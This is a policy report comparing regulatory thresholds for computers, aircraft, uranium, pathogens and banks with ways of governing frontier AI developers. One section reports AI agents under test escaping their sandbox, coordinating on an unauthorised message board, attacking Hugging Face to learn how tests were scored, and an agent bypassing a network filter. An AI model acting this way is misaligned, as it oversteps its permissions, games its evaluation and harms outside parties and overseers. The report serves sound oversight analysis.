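In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers because buyers could use them to design weapons or break codes. Officials measured performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They repeatedly raised the level at which a civilian buyer in countries such as China, Russia and India needed a licence:

| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) |
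|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold doubled about every 16 months on average, but it did not change for almost four years and then rose five times in two and a half years. A 1997 law added to the delay. It required exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and the president had to give Congress 180 days' notice before raising that figure. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, and Apple advertised it as a personal computer that the government classified as a weapon. Congress cut the notice period to 60 days in 2000.

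A computer that could help design a weapon in 1995 could still do so in 2002, but officials raised the threshold largely because such machines had become too common to control. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the system was ineffective because buyers could link many unrestricted computers together to match the performance of a restricted one. It also criticised the government for raising thresholds without properly studying the effect on national security.

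In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind scientific simulations often need. It multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for all others. The first threshold was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A machine with non-vector processors could perform 2.5 trillion operations per second before it needed a licence, but one with vector processors could perform only about 0.83 trillion.

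Adjusted Peak Performance, the measure the US Commerce Department adopted in 2006 for its export controls on computers, suited the weapons simulations of the time. But it counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, and developers train AI models mostly with shorter numbers. The department therefore had to introduce another measure when it restricted AI chips in 2022.

### From weight to stall speed

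In 2004 the FAA created a class of simple recreational aircraft, called light-sport aircraft, with easier certification than ordinary aeroplanes. Land planes in the class could weigh at most 1,320 pounds (599 kg) and had to be able to fly as slowly as 45 knots without stalling (losing the lift that keeps them in the air). A plane with a low stall speed can land slowly, and a slower crash is easier to survive.

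The weight limit for light-sport aeroplanes discouraged some safety improvements, since a stronger cabin or sturdier undercarriage could push a plane over it. In July 2025 the FAA dropped the limit and relied mainly on stall speed. It had made a similar change when it rewrote Part 23, replacing weight with passenger numbers. Light-sport aeroplanes may now stall at up to 61 knots with flaps set for landing. Pilots with the simplest licence may fly those that stall at up to 59 knots with flaps up, compared with 45 before.

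The FAA took two years to turn its proposal into a final rule, which came 21 years after it set the weight limit. The change also allows more dangerous crashes. The energy in a crash rises with weight and with the square of speed, so a 3,000-pound plane at 59 knots carries almost four times as much energy as a 1,320-pound plane at 45 knots. The FAA judged the extra risk acceptable partly because heavier planes can protect their occupants better. To find out whether it was right, it will need accident records from the new aircraft, which it could not begin certifying until July 2026.

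### The 20% threshold for uranium

The 20% boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium dates from the 1950s. It appears in the IAEA's definitions, the thresholds for guarding nuclear material and many national rules, so no single body can change it, and none is required to review it.

In *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, published in Science in June 2024, Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman and colleagues argued that uranium enriched to just below 20% could fuel a bomb without further enrichment. They estimated that several hundred kilograms to about a tonne would be enough for an explosion comparable to Hiroshima. Their co-author Richard Garwin had designed the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test. The group called for a new government study and suggested a limit of 10% to 12% for power reactor fuel.

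The question has become more pressing because developers of several new reactors plan to use fuel enriched to 19.75%, just below the threshold. Some of these reactors would need tonnes of it, but under the rules on guarding material, such a stock would be in Category II however large it was.

Defenders of the 20% threshold reply that such a bomb would be heavy and impractical, and that any country capable of building it would do better to enrich the uranium further. A bare sphere of uranium enriched to 20% must weigh roughly 800 kg to sustain a chain reaction, compared with about 50 kg at weapon grade. Lowering the limit would also force companies to redesign reactors or buy fuel more often.

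These replies are stronger against governments than against thieves, who probably could not enrich uranium themselves. But outsiders cannot check the main claim on either side, because the detailed weapon calculations are secret. A compromise would be to keep 20% as the legal definition but guard very large stocks of 10% to 20% uranium more strictly.

### Who can change the AI thresholds?

The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, a period they can extend by another three months. As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the figure.

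The threshold is also less rigid than most. A developer above it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Officials can therefore correct some misclassifications without changing the threshold, but only for models they know about.

American lawmakers have kept more of the decision for themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Department could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution of Congress, which must pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature. This would stop the department from widening its own powers, but would probably slow changes. California's law on frontier developers requires a state department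 to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

### How quickly does a compute threshold go out of date?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by researchers including Epoch AI staff, estimates how quickly better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance. Based on more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023, it finds that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is about a threefold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Later work by Epoch AI, based on scores across many benchmarks, suggests that the rate could be closer to sixfold a year, again with wide uncertainty.

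The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the 2024 range) | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of the 2024 range) | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |

After two years, the highest and lowest figures differ about elevenfold. The 2024 estimates also measure how well models predict text, but a specific dangerous ability, such as finding security flaws, could improve faster or slower. An automatic index for compute would therefore be much less reliable than one for prices.

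It is also unclear whether the threshold should fall or rise. If a regulator wants to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, it has to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If it wants to cover only the most advanced models, it has to raise the threshold, because the compute used to train them has grown roughly fourfold a year. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ for the first aim, if training efficiency triples each year, or rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ for the second.

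The AI Act has elements of both aims. It defines the relevant abilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold over time. But it also lists better algorithms as a reason for the Commission to amend the threshold, and better algorithms would normally justify lowering it.

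## Why do tiers built on dangerous materials transfer poorly to AI models?

Regulators can sort plutonium and anthrax into tiers because they can identify the material, know its danger before work begins, and lock it up. A finished AI model is harder to classify and secure. Its developer discovers many of its abilities only by testing it, and a thief can copy its weights without removing anything. Training a frontier model is easier to regulate because it still takes huge numbers of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity.

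### What makes a material easy to classify

| Condition | Plutonium | Pathogens | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger belongs to an identifiable substance | Yes | Mostly, though the procedure matters too | Partly: it also depends on the model's tools, safeguards and users |
| Officials know the danger before work begins | Yes, from physics | Usually, from past infections or related organisms | Often not until the developer has trained and tested the model |
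| Inspectors can count it | Yes, by weight | Poorly, because a few cells can grow into a large stock | They can count known copies but not secret ones |
| It stays where someone puts it | Yes, unless someone moves it | Yes, unless it infects someone or escapes | No: people can copy it over a network, and it can act on distant computers |

Anyone can check whether two files of model weights are identical by comparing short digital fingerprints. But the fingerprint changes if someone alters a single number, and further training can add abilities or stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. A regulator who listed a model by its fingerprint would miss its modified versions.

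The select agent rules have a milder form of this problem, because weakened strains excluded from the rules can lose that exclusion if they mutate. The biosafety level also depends on the procedure, but a committee can review a laboratory's procedures in advance. By contrast, a popular AI model has millions of users who each decide what to do with it.

### Anthropic's copy of the biosafety levels

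In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment that introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled on the biosafety levels:

| Level | Models it covered in 2023 |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little practical help beyond what a search engine gives |
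| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than from search engines or textbooks, or some ability to act autonomously |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined |

Critics soon pointed out that CDC and NIH could base their biosafety levels on organisms that scientists had handled for decades, while Anthropic had to describe ASL-3 before it had built such a model. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before it reached ASL-3.

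Biosafety officials also have to classify things they have never seen. When the virus that causes Covid-19 appeared, CDC advised within weeks that laboratories should grow it at BSL-3. Under the US biosafety manual, laboratories should handle close relatives of BSL-4 organisms at BSL-4 until they have enough data to decide otherwise. This works because a new coronavirus resembles older ones. But a new AI model may have an ability none of its predecessors had, so resemblance is a weaker guide.

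Anthropic also defined danger relative to what people could do without AI. A model could drop to a lower level if defences improved, much as a virus can require fewer precautions once there is a vaccine, or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. One early critic accepted the first reason but objected that the second could give companies an incentive to make such information available by other means. The critic added that a search engine company might report suspicious searches to the police, while an AI developer might not.

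Anthropic's original scheme used one label for both a model and the precautions around it, whereas biosafety separates risk groups from biosafety levels. After Anthropic revised the scheme in October 2024, capability thresholds described what a model could do, and ASLs described the safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. The biosafety manual takes a similar approach to unfamiliar organisms.

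### Version 3.0 and the biological thresholds

Under version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic publishes both risk reports on its models and roadmaps of the safeguards it plans to build. It also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Laboratories that handle Ebola may not relax their precautions because a rival is about to publish.

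There are now two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon. It crosses CB-2 if it can significantly help expert teams to make new ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

It is difficult to decide what counts as significant help. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, because a model could speed up experts' work on known weapons without helping them invent a new one. But another assessor could reach a different verdict from the same evidence, whereas nuclear inspectors who weigh a container of plutonium can disagree only within the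 error of their instruments.

### OpenAI's Critical level for Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra as its first model at that level.

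A laboratory that orders anthrax knows which rules apply before the parcel arrives. OpenAI had to decide how to handle its model for 25 days without knowing whether it belonged in the company's highest tier. The precautionary pause was sensible, but the company could not apply it to work its staff had already done.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a federal scale that would give every developer the same definitions, but developers could not use it to determine, before training, which level their next model will reach. Officials could require the precautions of the next higher level until tests show that a model does not need them. This would make early work on a harmless model more expensive, and it would depend on tests good enough to justify relaxing the precautions.

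### When models under test reached outside systems

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had reported that advanced models had left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda, who study nuclear policy, mention these reports in a September essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian.

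The largest known case began at OpenAI in July. The company was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, in a sandbox meant to have no outside connection. Rebecca Gibbons writes in War on the Rocks that the agents set up an unauthorised message board, divided into teams, found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be seeking information about how the test was scored.

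Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had misconfigured, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

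Outsiders raised the alarm about both the July attack and the live anthrax that Dugway shipped believing it was dead. A Maryland laboratory managed to grow the spores, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

Anthrax got out of Dugway because the facility's method of killing spores was unreliable, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited a weakness in the barrier containing them because doing so helped with their task. A safety cabinet only has to contain bacteria drifting on air currents, but an AI sandbox has to withstand a model that is good at hacking, and each new model may be better at it than the one the sandbox was designed for.

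An escaped pathogen is worse in one respect, because nobody can shut down a virus that has infected someone outside the laboratory. A developer can end an incident by shutting the model down as long as the weights remain on its own machines, although any damage remains. The published accounts describe agents acting on outside computers, but they do not describe the models' weights being copied out of the company. A stolen copy of the weights would be more like the virus, because the developer could not reach it.

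### Why a stolen copy leaves no gap in the inventory

Nuclear accountants calculate how much material a store should contain by adding receipts to the opening stock and subtracting shipments, then compare the result with the measured stock. The next table applies this method to two imaginary cases, a plutonium store and a developer's copies of one model. A thief has taken 8 kg of plutonium from the store and a copy of the model's weights from the developer.

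| | Plutonium store | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 kg | 3 copies |
| Added | 40 kg | 2 copies |
| Removed with permission | 30 kg | 1 copy |
| Expected stock | 110 kg | 4 copies |
| Measured stock | 102 kg | 4 copies |
| Shortfall | 8 kg | None |

Inspectors would investigate if one significant quantity of plutonium went missing from a facility. Someone who steals an AI model by copying its weights leaves the original in place, so the developer's inventory would still balance. More frequent or more precise counts would not detect the theft.

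Stealing even one copy of a model's weights is also dangerous, because the thief can make as many more copies as they have storage for, whereas a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and could be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

Developers can instead monitor the data leaving their systems. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At a limit of one megabyte per second, the same theft would take more than eleven days, giving security staff time to notice. The limit does not help against someone who carries a drive out of the building, or who copies the weights from a partner's data centre with weaker controls.

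Pathogens are a better precedent here than plutonium. Laboratories that hold select agents keep an inventory, but a scientist could take a drop from a vial and grow a new stock without leaving a noticeable gap in it. This is one reason the Tier 1 rules rely on barriers, alarms and checks on staff. A regulator could require similar measures for the most dangerous models. In a 2024 paper on governing frontier AI (discussed below), Belfield used five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND and reported that no AI company could yet reliably keep out criminal syndicates or malicious insiders. Companies have improved their security since then.

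Controls that depend on knowing who holds a dangerous material don't carry over to an AI model once its developer publishes the weights. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that little can then be done to stop the model from spreading. CDC can order a laboratory to destroy its registered stocks, but nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded a model.

### Can governments control the training instead?

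The case for borrowing from nuclear regulation is strongest before a model exists. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier training depends on large, visible data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips. Many of the steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Belfield estimated that by 2030 the largest training run could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and 5 gigawatts of power, as much power as a city of a million people.

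Under Belfield's proposal, a developer would notify the government before a large training run and submit a risk assessment. Such runs might later need approval, as some dangerous biological experiments do. Companies that refused could not accumulate enough chips for such a run. Belfield concedes that regulating models' abilities would be more direct, but developers often learn of these too late.

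Auditors could look for undeclared runs by sending a cryptographic puzzle to chips chosen at random. A chip busy with secret training would fail to answer in time, and the auditor would learn nothing about the computation. In the simplest case, where every busy chip fails, 29 puzzles would give auditors a 95% chance of catching an undeclared run on a tenth of a data centre's chips.

Martin and Kelly (2026) also focus on the process in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is a good answer to the claim that AI leaves nothing to inspect, because an auditor can confirm that a company declared a training run and tested the model before release. But such an audit cannot find a copy of the model that someone has already taken, for the same reason that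 an inventory cannot.

Belfield says his case would weaken if more compute stopped producing better models, if electricity were hard to concentrate in one place, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers could spread training across many sites. Better algorithms already cut the compute needed for a given ability every year. The largest training runs would stay visible, but a developer content to match last year's best model could do so with fewer chips.

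### What inspectors would learn

Inspections can also reveal too much. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. More inspections would have made it easier to tell underground tests from earthquakes, but they would also have made spying easier. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

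Daley (2026) uses this history in *Proving the Negative* to examine a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare training runs above a set amount of compute, and a joint body would check records of chip use. Daley considers large runs moderately visible. But records detailed enough to prove compliance could expose commercial or military secrets, and better tools for analysing them would increase that risk. A country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead would also have little reason to take part.

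These difficulties are greatest between rivals. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) distinguish the IAEA's inspections of civil nuclear programmes from arms control, in which countries check each other's compliance with an agreement. They complain that people who borrow from nuclear history for AI often confuse the two. A national licence for AI developers avoids much of Daley's problem, because a government can protect a domestic company's secrets by law and punish an examiner who leaks them.

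### The debate on the nuclear analogy

LaRoche and Panda object more broadly in *Foreign Affairs* that governments built nuclear weapons and still control them, while private companies with strong commercial motives develop most advanced AI. They also argue that nuclear technology has relatively few uses, whereas AI is spreading through nearly every industry. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the essay, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models.

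The essay also questions how well the nuclear system worked. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland dropped theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built bombs anyway. If pressure and cost explain much of the restraint, a government that copied the IAEA's categories and inspections for AI would copy only part of what limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

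Gibbons contrasts American nuclear commanders, who aim for "surety" (keeping weapons safe, secure and always under control), with AI companies, which make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. The upper material tiers are therefore an awkward fit for AI, since guards and locked rooms work best for things that few people need to use. A company could keep a model's weights under strict guard and still sell access over the internet, but it would then also have to control what customers do with the model.

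Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn go further in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, arguing that the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation raises false hopes of stopping the spread of models and distracts from AI's economic benefits. Their argument is persuasive for models in general, many of which anyone can download, but less so for the few training runs at the frontier, where Belfield's specific evidence about chips and power does not depend on AI resembling nuclear weapons.

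The two sides agree more than the titles of their work suggest. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), the critics say governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Belfield's plan also begins with national rules.

### What a compute-based tier could reach

| Activity | Could a compute-based tier reach it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
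| Training a frontier model in one large data centre | Yes | It takes months and a large share of the company's chips |
| Training one model across many sites | Partly | Each site may look too small to matter unless operators pool their records |
| Serving a model to millions of people | Yes, if the rule also counts compute in use | Large services need large clusters |
| Adapting or distilling an existing model | Mostly not | It can take a tiny fraction of the original compute |
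| Running a stolen or published copy for a small group | No | A few servers may be enough |
| Giving a model under test access to the internet | Only if the model is already in a tier | The danger comes from the connection and the model's abilities |

Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, and a late copy may be nearly as capable as the finished model. If strict security were required only after the final tests, a thief could steal one of these copies before then. A regulator using a compute-based tier would therefore have to require strong security before training began, when the developer can calculate how much compute the training will use but does not yet know how dangerous the model will be.

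## Do tiers built on institutions fit AI developers?

Tiers built on institutions only partly fit AI developers. A rule for the whole company can cover its security, staff and internally used models, which a rule for individual models may miss. Several American laws and bills therefore set thresholds by a developer's revenue or research spending. But neither figure measures what a model can do once other people have a copy, and a small company can publish a capable model.

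### The case for regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should apply mainly to large developers, because companies change more slowly than their models. They call this approach **entity-based regulation**.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which gives better answers when it spends more compute on each question. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that could outperform many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have been below the threshold. Lawmakers would also have to keep settling technical questions, such as whether compute counts twice when a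 training run fails and restarts from a saved copy.

A rule that took effect when a model showed dangerous abilities would have a different problem, because developers could avoid it by not looking for those abilities.

Some dangers also don't come from any single model. Suppose a company has one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows nothing about making pathogens, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass review, even though the two could be dangerous together. A company might fail to stop a rival government from stealing a secret training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems.

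Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI services are more like a bank's products than like drugs, because developers keep changing them and attackers keep looking for weaknesses. Regulators can approve a drug itself, since it rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after shipping it, but they supervise the bank because its products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail.

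Their sample rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They don't specify the duties, which could range from public disclosure to the kind of constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

### Comparison with G-SIB designation

| | G-SIB designation | Rules for large AI developers |
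|---|---|---|
| Boundary variable | Score built from 13 indicators | Revenue or research spending, sometimes combined with training compute |
| What it stands for | Damage the bank's own failure would do | Capacity to build frontier models |
| How a firm's figure is measured | Mostly as a share of a worldwide total | In dollars |
| Number of tiers | Five buckets | Usually one or two |
| What the firm must do | Hold more capital in each higher bucket | Publish safety plans, report incidents and, under some rules, accept audits |
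| Effect if the firm shrinks | Its failure would do less damage | None on models it has already released |

A bank's capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, so supervisors do not have to predict which loans will go bad. AI has no close equivalent. A safety plan helps mainly against the dangers its writers foresaw, and insurance could compensate the victims of a cyberattack but would not stop it.

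### Revenue thresholds in American law

California's SB 53 has two tiers. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Revenue from any business counts, including Google's advertising. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a test based on the company alone, but say one that combines company and model criteria could be a sensible intermediate step.

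| Law or bill | Upper threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same as California's | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports, audits | Enacted by October 2026 |
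| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Depends on the developer's size; the June draft used $500 million in revenue | Risk plans, incident reports, independent audits | Introduced on 23 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | A very large model, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Tests, safety plans, incident reports, regular outside reviews | Private draft, shared with Congress by early November 2026 |

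CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is emerging on published safety frameworks, and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger discussion draft, which would have required audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The bill's requirements still increase with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In mid-September it was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If it passed, federal rules would replace the frontier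 safety laws in all three states.

The two federal proposals differ over who could stop a developer. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier, when an auditor first finds a gap.

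Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in losses. Only dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control would count. No incident disclosed by the leading developers has done damage on that scale, so the department would have to persuade the judge with a forecast.

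### What a revenue threshold misses

The G-SIB score measures how much harm a bank's failure would cause. But an AI developer's model can do harm while the company is doing well, and any published weights remain available even if the company goes bankrupt.

Four imaginary developers show who would be covered:

| Developer | Revenue | Research spending | Largest model (FLOP) | In California's upper tier? | Over Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion? |
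|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sells a frontier chatbot | $5 billion | $4 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| B has no product yet | None | $1.5 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | No, only the lower one | Yes |
| C publishes the weights of a model almost as good as A's | $100 million | $300 million | 9 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| D, a spin-off, adapts C's model | $5 million | $20 million | C's model, slightly altered | No | No |

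Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is a real counterpart to Developer B. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 but had nothing to sell. A spending test can cover such a company, which is a good reason to include one, as Anthropic's draft does.

Developer C is harder to deal with. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If Developer A finds in January that its new model can help amateurs make a weapon, a downloadable model of similar general ability could be available by May, though the lag for that ability might be longer or shorter. By comparison, a bank that moves up a bucket has fourteen months before its higher surcharge takes effect.

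Some open-weight developers are large. Meta and Alibaba have both published model weights, and each has revenue well above $500 million. But California's law would cover them only if they had also trained a model above the compute threshold.

Developer D might look like an attempt to evade the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that a sham split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. This works if A secretly controls D, but not if D's founders resigned from A and downloaded C's model.

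The best argument for entity-based rules is that frontier training remains expensive and concentrated. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A new danger will probably appear first at one of them, so rules for those firms could give the government early warning. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for what to do if dangerous abilities then spread to much smaller developers. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty.

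A size threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide whom to inspect first, but a poor way to decide which models are dangerous.

### Examiners who work inside the bank

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks. The examiners read internal records and question staff, and their agencies can order changes. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its governance, a restriction that lasted until 2025. Large banks must accept the examiners and pay for this supervision through compulsory fees.

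Examiners can still become too deferential. In 2014 journalists published recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner, had secretly made while assigned to Goldman Sachs. In the recordings, her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank, although the New York Fed rejected the criticism. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors knew about serious weaknesses but were slow to use their powers.

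### Peer review after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 convinced American utilities that one company's bad performance could turn the public against all of them. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a dues-funded body that sends teams of experts from across the industry to review each plant. In the Los Angeles Times, David Victor, a political scientist on INPO's advisory board, credits the institute with making plants safer and more profitable, and proposes a similar body for AI.

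INPO can't close a plant, but it can embarrass a plant's managers in front of their peers, and its ratings have affected insurance premiums. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer review, which was much more effective there once the regulator had acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut it down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then issued a scathing assessment of the utility's management, and the utility's top executives soon left.

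Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that companies no longer expect the government to step in if they fail to regulate themselves. He also expects developers to be reluctant to lend out key engineers or risk leaking trade secrets. Utilities in different regions had less reason to worry about this because most did not compete for the same customers.

### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

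On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The evaluators are supposed to catch problems that tests of a finished model miss. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it.

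Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members have office space, company laptops and access to internal tools. They can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom, and SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

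OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, to look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that it may publicly explain the limits on its work.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a separate test of its monitoring.
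- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, explains that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but concludes that they do not meet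 Altman's pledge. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

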